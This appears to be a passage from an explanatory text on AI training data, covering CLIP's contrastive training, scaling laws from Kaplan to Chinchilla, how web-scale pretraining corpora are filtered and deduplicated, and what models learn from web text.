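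The researchers had matched those 1,500 hashtags to ImageNet's categories, and on the 1,000-category test this set worked better than larger ones. ImageNet therefore influenced which web data they used. Both projects also kept a fixed list of categories, so their models could not recognise anything outside it without further training.

### Matching images with captions

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learns from image captions, which can describe anything. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because one picture can have many different captions. Predicting which words a caption contained, regardless of their order, was three times as efficient. Predicting only which caption belonged to which picture was four times as efficient again.

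CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that does the same for a text. Training uses batches of N matching pairs. For every picture and every caption in the batch, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives an N×N table. A batch of three pairs might look like this, with invented numbers:

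| | "Our dog at the beach" | "The old bridge at dusk" | "Anna's birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **0.30** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the bridge | 0.10 | **0.30** | 0.15 |
| Photo of the cake | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.25** |

The real pairs are on the diagonal, in bold. Training raises these N similarities and lowers the other N² − N. To do this, it treats each row as a multiple-choice question with the right caption as the answer. For picture i and caption j with similarity s_ij, the probability is

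p_ij = exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)

where τ, the temperature, determines how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP adjusts τ during training, starting from 0.07. At that value, the dog photo gets its own caption with a probability of 0.77, a loss of 0.26 nats. The program then does the same for each column, asking which picture goes with a given caption. For the dog caption the probability is 0.92 and the loss 0.08. The overall loss is the average over all rows and columns. Learning by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones is called contrastive learning.

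The real batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each table had about a billion entries and the model had to find each image's caption among 32,768 candidates. The model was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picking the closest match. Using these sentences instead of bare category names raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 wordings added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on them. An earlier attempt to classify ImageNet pictures using web text reached only 11.5%, but CLIP had ten times as much data and probably over a thousand times as much computation.

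This result persuaded many people that image recognition could work without purpose-made training labels. But ResNet-50 was already about five years old, and the best model at the time scored 88.4%. CLIP was also weak on specialised tasks such as classifying satellite images and detecting tumours.

CLIP was still tied to ImageNet. OpenAI found CLIP's training pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, including all the entries in WordNet, the database from which ImageNet took its categories. The team also compared training methods by how quickly they improved accuracy on ImageNet. People wrote CLIP's captions, though not to train a model. Radford and colleagues note that researchers had variously described earlier work of this kind as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

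### Scaling laws

A laboratory that accepted all this still had to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens from an extended version of GPT-2's training text. With plenty of data, the loss depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

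L(N) ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of model parameters (N) lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6% when data is the limiting factor. These relationships are power laws, and they held over several orders of magnitude.

The shape of a network mattered much less than its size. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This helps explain why so much effort moved from architecture to data and computation. A team could run cheap experiments with small models to estimate how much a larger one would improve, but it had no comparable way to forecast the gain from a new architecture.

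The main cost of scaling is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model trained on D tokens, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google's DeepMind, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

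Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), another DeepMind team, found that this was far too little. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The learning rate normally falls during training, and the final loss is lowest when the rate finishes falling as the data runs out. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models and measured some losses partway through, while the learning rate was still high, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Longer training therefore looked more necessary at small budgets than it was, so the need for data seemed to grow more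 slowly with budget than it does.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with a formula that has three terms:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant, 1.69 nats, is the irreducible error, an estimate of the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It reflects the unpredictability of text, as in the tea and wine example. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Both shrink slowly as the model and dataset grow, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

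To test their conclusion, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations, close to the number for Gopher. The table applies the formula to both models and to a hypothetical smaller one.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
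| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.183 | 0.086 | 1.96 |

Gopher's predicted loss is 0.05 nats higher than Chinchilla's, mainly because it was trained on too little text. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. It had already passed the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected for June 2023. The formula does not predict such gains on particular tasks, and researchers disagree about whether new abilities appear suddenly as the loss falls.

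Chinchilla and Gopher were the only two large models in the comparison. They differed in size and data, but Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the text used to measure its loss, so they put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a concern.

### Why architecture still mattered

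The finding that shape matters little applies to transformers, and choosing a transformer over earlier kinds of network mattered a great deal. Many earlier language models, including ELMo and ULMFiT, used LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer can use information from any earlier token directly. It can also process all the positions in a training passage at once, which suits the chips used for training. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same text, LSTMs did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, which had more text before them to use. Spending the same money on larger LSTMs would probably have been much less effective.

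No accepted theory yet explains why the power laws hold, and Kaplan and colleagues admitted that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Their own formulas must break down at some point, because they imply that the loss eventually falls to zero, and language is too unpredictable for that.

### What later work revised

The numbers in the Chinchilla formula are less certain than they look. Hoffmann's team used three methods to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, and the answers ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. The formula gives the lowest figure, with margins of error so narrow that they exclude the results of the other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the work from partly reconstructed data and disputes those margins. The dispute affects the formula's constants more than the main advice to increase model size and data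 about equally, because the other two methods also supported that advice.

A bigger change is in what developers want to optimise. The usual summary of Hoffmann's results is 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. It ignores the computation needed to use the model afterwards. The imaginary small model in the table has a slightly higher predicted loss than Chinchilla, but needs only about a tenth of the computation to generate each token. The prediction is rough, since Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens. Still, for a model with millions of users, the saving could easily outweigh the small loss in quality. For this reason, developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

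This requires far more text than the Chinchilla results implied. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would need 140 billion tokens, but the version in the table uses a hundred times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was high quality. Their formula cannot show this, because it counts all tokens equally.

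## How a web-scale training corpus is built

Developers discard most of the text they collect for pretraining. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, started with 245 billion web pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), removing exact copies left 97 billion. The English and technical pages among them held 111 trillion tokens, and later steps reduced that to 9.7 trillion.

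A hypothetical web page about repairing bicycle gears, written by an amateur cyclist, can show where pipelines remove text. The page has a site menu, a cookie notice, three paragraphs of explanation, a long list of tooth counts and one mild swear word. Pipelines order their steps differently, but most include the ones below.

### From crawl to plain text

A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has published its crawls since 2007, and most public corpora start from them because crawling at that scale is expensive. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders don't know how these companies' crawlers discover pages or which pages they collect first. He cites research suggesting that such choices can favour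 older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. If few sites link to the cyclist's page, a crawler may never reach it, and later steps cannot make up for its absence.

The downloaded page is HTML code, so a program has to extract the readable text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but it keeps a lot of menus and other boilerplate. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The team trained identical models on the ready-made text and on text they had extracted with an open-source program, and the models trained on the extracted text did clearly better. Extraction should remove the cyclist's menu, but it can also remove useful text. Reflection wrote its own extraction program because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics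 and code.

A small classifier then estimates the probability that the page is in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65, while C4, an earlier corpus from Google, required 0.99. A high threshold is especially likely to exclude pages that mix languages.

### Rules and a list of forbidden words

The next filters are meant to remove gibberish, advertising and lists of keywords. DeepMind's rules for MassiveText, the corpus used to train Gopher, checked how long a page was, whether it contained common words and how much of its text was repeated. The builders of many later corpora adopted these rules. C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped any page with a curly bracket, which is common in program code.

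Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules one by one. The punctuation rule brought the largest gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that removed less text, they calculated more than 50 statistics for a good and a bad sample of web pages and looked for values that were more common in the bad one. They derived 16 candidate rules this way, trained a model on the output of each, and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. Together these three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

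One of the three drops any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The list of tooth counts could easily push the cyclist's page over that limit. Reflection found that the usual rules do much more damage to technical pages than to ordinary prose. Those rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages that Reflection eventually kept, so it sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for each subject.

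To build C4, Google's researchers dropped every web page that contained any entry from a list of about 400 "bad words". Staff at the picture agency Shutterstock had compiled the list to keep those words out of search suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of the removed pages into 50 clusters and found that only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations such as "gay" and "lesbian" were especially likely to be removed.

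They also used software to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. The exact percentages are uncertain because the software was trained on tweets and census figures for the places they came from, but errors in the dialect labels are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The gap could arise without anyone at Google intending it, because the list contains words that some groups use in ordinary conversation or to describe themselves.

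### Learned quality filters

Developers cannot separate good explanations from dull ones with rules about form, so they also train classifiers to recognise "quality". For years, the examples of quality came partly from GPT-2's training data, which consisted of pages chosen through Reddit votes, so those votes also influenced which other pages were selected. To select web text for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on GPT-2's pages, Wikipedia and books. The Pile, an open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, likewise dropped web pages that were too unlike GPT-2's.

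Penedo and colleagues instead had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for how useful they would be in teaching schoolchildren. They trained a much smaller classifier to predict these scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb. They kept only pages that scored 3 or more. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

With the same amount of training, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% rather than 46%. But it was worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 29.9 instead of 23.8 on a sample of Reddit posts, though it was 10.2 instead of 12.2 on academic papers. The filter had kept more text about education and history and less about entertainment, business and travel. Schoolbook-like text unsurprisingly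 helps with exam questions, but a developer who cared most about casual conversation might prefer the unfiltered version. The cyclist's page teaches something useful that isn't on a school syllabus, so it could well score 2 and be removed.

### Removing near-copies with MinHash

Another site may have copied the cyclist's page and added its own header. Finding exact copies is easy, but finding near-copies requires comparing documents with one another. Comparing every pair of Reflection's 97 billion pages at a million pairs a second would take about 150 million years. MinHash, a method from 1997, avoids nearly all of these comparisons. Leskovec (2025) explains it in three steps in *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets.

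A program first turns each document into the set of all the short sequences in it. For FineWeb these are runs of five consecutive words. The overlap of documents A and B is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure is stricter than it sounds because changing one word affects up to five runs. Three scattered changes in a 100-word passage reduce its overlap with the original to 73%.

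A hash function then assigns every run an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. The run with the smallest number in A and B together is equally likely to be any of their runs. The two recorded numbers match if that run is in both documents and differ otherwise, so the probability of a match is exactly s. Using 100 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers.

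Finally, the program divides the signature into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers agree in at least one band. The program can find such pairs by grouping documents with identical bands, without going through all the others. The probability of catching a pair is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 5, a pair with 80% overlap agrees on any given band with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328. The chance that it disagrees on all 20 bands is 0.672²⁰ ≈ 0.00035, so the method catches 99.96% of such pairs. It catches 47% of pairs with 50% overlap and about 5% of pairs with 30% overlap. The table applies the formula to these settings and to those of two real corpora.

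| Overlap | 20 bands of 5 | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 47% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 99.96% | 92% | 99.5% |

More hashes per band mean fewer false alarms, and more bands mean fewer misses. RefinedWeb's 9,000 hashes give a sharper cut-off than FineWeb's 112 but need far more computation. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes 20 bands of 450 hashes, whereas Penedo and colleagues describe 450 bands of 20. The second version is almost certainly right, because 20 bands of 450 would catch only about a fifth of pairs with 99% overlap.

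Developers differ in how they handle candidate pairs, which are documents flagged as possible duplicates. Reflection usually checks them with a slower word-by-word comparison and keeps the document that comes from the preferred source or is of higher quality. Penedo and colleagues treated every candidate pair as duplicates and grouped pairs that shared a document. If A matched C and C matched B, they kept one of the three at random, even if A and B did not match.

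Removing more duplicates does not always improve a training corpus, which surprised the FineWeb team. Common Crawl downloads many pages again in later snapshots. When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, they lost as much as 90% of the oldest ones, and the resulting model was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, and the model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists, apparently because good pages stay online and get crawled again, while a lot of junk appears only once.

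Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave a much better model. As a result, a page can appear in FineWeb dozens of times. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the project to other languages, instead describes removing duplicates across each whole language, then using the number of copies found to decide which documents to repeat in training.

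### Mixing the sources

Web pages are only part of the final mixture. In Beam's pretraining, English web text made up 35% of the tokens, code 35%, science and mathematics 24%, and web text in other languages 5%. Reflection repeated some sources more than others, so the model trained on the code about 2.3 times on average and on the English web text 1.5 times. Reflection excluded code with restrictive licences, and when several projects contained the same file, it kept the copy from the most popular project, measured by GitHub stars and forks.

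For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI drew a mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from its pool of 9 trillion. Academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the mixture, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), and the developers repeated documents that their quality filters rated highly. They left small but valuable collections for a later stage of training, because these would have little effect among trillions of tokens. While preparing a mixture, AI developers generally also remove text that matches test questions, and some filter out harmful material.

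| Corpus | Size | Sources | Main test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, 2019 | 40 GB | pages linked from Reddit | Reddit votes |
| C4, 2019 | 172 billion tokens | one Common Crawl snapshot | rules and a word blocklist |
| The Pile, 2020 | 340 billion tokens | web pages, books, papers, code and others | for web pages, similarity to WebText |
| RefinedWeb, 2023 | 500 billion tokens released | Common Crawl only | rules about form |
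| FineWeb, 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | Common Crawl only | rules chosen by benchmark scores |
| Dolma 3 Mix, 2025 | 6 trillion tokens | web pages, academic PDFs, code and others | learned quality scores |

Books and licensed text are the hardest part to examine. The Pile included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library, and outsiders could discover this because EleutherAI had published the collection. OpenAI's public summary mentions licensed datasets from other companies, but Orr notes that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether those datasets include their work.

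### A contest between datasets

ImageNet's contest fixed the data and let researchers compete on the model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the architecture and training procedure. Entrants try to choose the best training set from up to 15.7 trillion tokens of barely processed web text, and a separate track also allows other sources. Each entrant then trains a standard model on the chosen data and runs it on 53 tests.

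The smallest version of the contest uses a model with 412 million parameters and takes about 26 hours on a single advanced chip, while the largest takes 7,300 hours. Small experiments are useful only if the ranking of datasets carries over to larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data and found that results for models of 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at the smallest size and 0.98 with results at 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers could now test filters on small models and use the best on larger ones, much as they had once developed architectures on CIFAR-10 and moved the best to ImageNet.

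Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments. Changing only the details of the quality classifier moved one model's MMLU score between 35% and 44%. The best classifier was simple and looked only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its performance depended on the choice of examples. Its examples of good text were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by GPT-4. People's opinions of a page's quality were a poor guide to whether it would make good training data.

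The final DataComp-LM dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it reached 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. A better dataset can therefore raise scores as much as a large increase in computation. But the contest defines a good dataset as one that raises scores on its chosen tests, all of which are public.

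Reflection's results suggest that there is no single "quality" for classifiers to detect. It compared how several classifiers and another model ranked about 100 documents. The rank correlation with that model was 0.02 for DataComp-LM's classifier, 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu's and 0.88 for Reflection's own. Reflection had trained its classifier on similar judgements, so its high correlation is unsurprising. A training experiment gives better evidence: a model trained on data selected by DataComp-LM's classifier would have needed 35% more computation to reach the same loss on general web text as one trained on data selected by Reflection's, although Reflection also chose that text.

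### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the public stock of human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens are a small fraction of that stock, but Reflection discarded more than 90% of the English and technical text it had collected. A developer that filters this strictly could run short of text much sooner.

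*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same data were nearly as good as new data, but that the benefit of repetition faded after that. Beam's average of 1.7 passes is well within that limit.

Website owners are also closing their sites to crawlers. A site can publish a robots.txt file listing which crawlers may visit which pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within about a year, new robots.txt rules had put roughly 5% of C4's tokens off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

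Robots.txt is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Since 2025, the internet company Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. Reddit, whose users chose GPT-2's training pages without pay, now sells Google and OpenAI access to its content. These restrictions are likely to change the mix of training data as well as reduce the amount, because owners of news sites and busy forums have more reason to object than owners of online shops or abandoned pages. They also favour companies that can pay for access and those that collected web data early.

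Developers increasingly use language models to write new training text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that when successive models were trained on the output of earlier ones, rare content disappeared first and quality then declined. The experiments mostly replaced human text with generated text. Reflection took a more cautious approach. Between pretraining and post-training, it had models rewrite papers, textbooks and program code as exercises, tutorials and discussions, then checked the results against the sources or by running code. This gets more training out of good documents, but it still depends on someone having written them.

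### How labels came back

A base model given a question may answer it or produce more questions of the same kind. Developers returned to labelled data to turn base models into useful assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 and about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to the kinds of requests users make. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict the answers token by token, just as in pretraining. Writing answers is slow, so the contractors also ranked several of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

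L = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, but if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. GPT-3 then produced new answers, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts instead of from examples to copy.

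People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and the original was more than 100 times larger. A few tens of thousands of labelled prompts had made a large difference to a model trained on 300 billion tokens. But the contractors who compared answers for the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned the average preferences of a small group that OpenAI had selected and instructed.

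For some tasks, a program can replace the human judge. A mathematics problem may have a known final answer, and a programming exercise may come with tests that a correct solution passes. The label is then only the answer or the tests, and the model can use any method to reach a solution. Because no person has to check each attempt, developers can do this on an enormous scale. Reflection's main run of reinforcement learning produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists all three kinds of supervision in the data for Olmo 3, with separate collections for demonstrations, preferences and reinforcement learning.

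Someone still has to write the tests or find the right answers, and models now do part of this work too. For programming problems that had solutions but no tests, Reflection built tests from cases on which several solutions agreed, then confirmed that the tests rejected solutions known to be wrong. ImageNet's team had similarly relied on agreement among workers. Many requests, such as those for a fair summary or considerate advice, have no checkable answer. For these, developers still depend on the preferences of people or of models trained to imitate human preferences.

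## What models learn from web data

Every image used to train LeNet-5 was labelled with the correct digit, so it was clear before training what the model was supposed to learn. Nobody specifies in this way what a model should learn from a web corpus. Developers train the model to predict text or match images with captions, then test it to find out what else it can do. Its other abilities depend heavily on what the web contains and how often it appears there, but researchers disagree about how far a model can generalize beyond that data.

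### Shortcuts in labelled data

A label gives the right answer but not the way to reach it. Training reinforces the use of anything in the examples that predicts the label, including accidental patterns created by how people collected the examples. A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a pattern and fails on other data.

Reading comprehension is a well-documented case of models scoring well without the understanding a test is supposed to measure. The model gets a passage and a question about it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of problems with machine learning datasets, cites experiments in which models still found the right answers after researchers scrambled the words. In others, models did well after training on questions so incomplete that a person could do little more than guess. Question writers leave clues without meaning to. For example,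 if a question begins with "When" and the passage contains only one date, a model can pick that date without using the rest of the question or passage.

An ordinary test set doesn't reveal when a model is relying on clues in the questions, because the people who wrote the training questions also wrote the test questions and left the same clues in both. The score accurately estimates how well the model does on such questions, but it is poor evidence of comprehension.

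### Why predicting text teaches so many things

Web text requires many kinds of knowledge at once. The word after "Marie Curie was born in" depends on a fact, the line after a recipe's title on a format, and the next phrase of a contract or a teenager's diary on a style. Learning any of these lowers the loss. If a piece of knowledge affects a share q of all tokens and lowers the loss on each of them by δ nats, the average loss falls by

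ΔL = qδ

A model will probably learn common patterns well and rare facts badly, because common patterns do more to lower its average loss. As an invented example, suppose that learning when to close a bracket and learning Curie's birthplace each raise the probability of the right token from 0.01 to 0.5, which saves 3.9 nats. If brackets matter for one token in a thousand and the birthplace for one in a billion, the bracket rule lowers the average loss a million times as much. A model can also lower its loss by memorizing, word for word, passages that appear many times in its training data.

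Pretraining rewards a model for imitating many kinds of author, whether or not they are right. After "The council should lower", a tenants' newsletter might continue with "rents" and a shopkeepers' newsletter with "parking charges". A model that can tell from the earlier text who is writing will predict both better than one that always gives the more common view. On a page that promotes a quack cure, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting more praise for the cure. A base model therefore has no single set of views, and what it writes depends a good deal on whose writing the prompt resembles.

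Nobody specifies these skills, so researchers have to look for them afterwards. By 2020 they were probing models such as ELMo and BERT for knowledge of grammar, typically by testing whether a small classifier could recover properties such as a word's part of speech from the model's internal values. In *Which \*BERT?*, Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020) recommended that such studies examine the pretraining data as well as the model.

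### Why CLIP coped better with unfamiliar pictures

By the time OpenAI released CLIP, researchers had several test sets that used ImageNet's categories but different kinds of pictures. These included ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 (the new test set that Recht and colleagues built), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings and other artistic versions). Radford and colleagues reported that a standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on seven tests of this kind as on ImageNet itself. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these tests by up to 75%.

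Models with better ImageNet scores usually do better on the other tests too, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Effective robustness is the accuracy a model f has beyond what its ImageNet score predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β is a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. For ImageNetV2, the line from Recht and colleagues predicts that a model with 76.2% accuracy on the original test images, like the best CLIP model, will get about 64.4% on the new ones. CLIP models lost only about 6 points, which would leave the best one at about 70.2%, so its effective robustness is nearly 6 points.

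CLIP differed from earlier models in too many ways for its robustness to be attributed to any one of them. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used to name categories, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had largely ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

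To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one model on these images with the recovered text and another on the same images with ImageNet's labels. Both were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy, so learning from language made little or no difference to robustness when the images were the same.

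They also tried the reverse, training with almost no language on images from YFCC-15M, a more varied collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. They started from a network that had learned from the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the altered tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar. Changing the category sentences did not improve robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet's own images. That left the kind of images as the main cause of the robustness. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use varied images that nobody had sorted into categories.

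The models in these experiments were much weaker than OpenAI's, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues also left open why the varied images helped. CLIP might have learned more general features from them, or the training data might simply have included sketches and paintings.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguished between these explanations using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of LAION, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets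 of 57 million images and tested them on images sorted in the same way.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions such as drawings when its training data contained none. On unfamiliar photographs, such as ObjectNet's, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on the whole collection. Varied photographs therefore seem to prepare a model for other photographs, but most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings came from training on drawings. Training on photographs did help somewhat, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them.

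### Rare facts and rare objects

A model that learns mainly what its data contains should also know common things better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

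The document count is rough. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about obscure things, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether having relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer questions better. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents and chose 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

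Collecting more web text is unlikely to solve the problem, because facts that are rare in one corpus tend to be rare in others. The number of documents relevant to each question had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five corpora. Larger models knew more rare facts, but extrapolating the trend gives an implausibly large size for a model that could match people on them. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion parameters, and its results give over a quintillion. Neither figure is a useful forecast, because the trend comes from one family of models trained on the same data.

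Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern for images. "Zero-shot" usually describes a model doing a task without training examples for it, as when CLIP classifies ImageNet pictures. The team listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted the training pairs in which both image and caption contained each one. Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept followed a logarithmic trend:

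performance ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of training examples)

If each tenfold increase in examples raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 5 points, and the next 5 points would take 9,000 more examples. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data.

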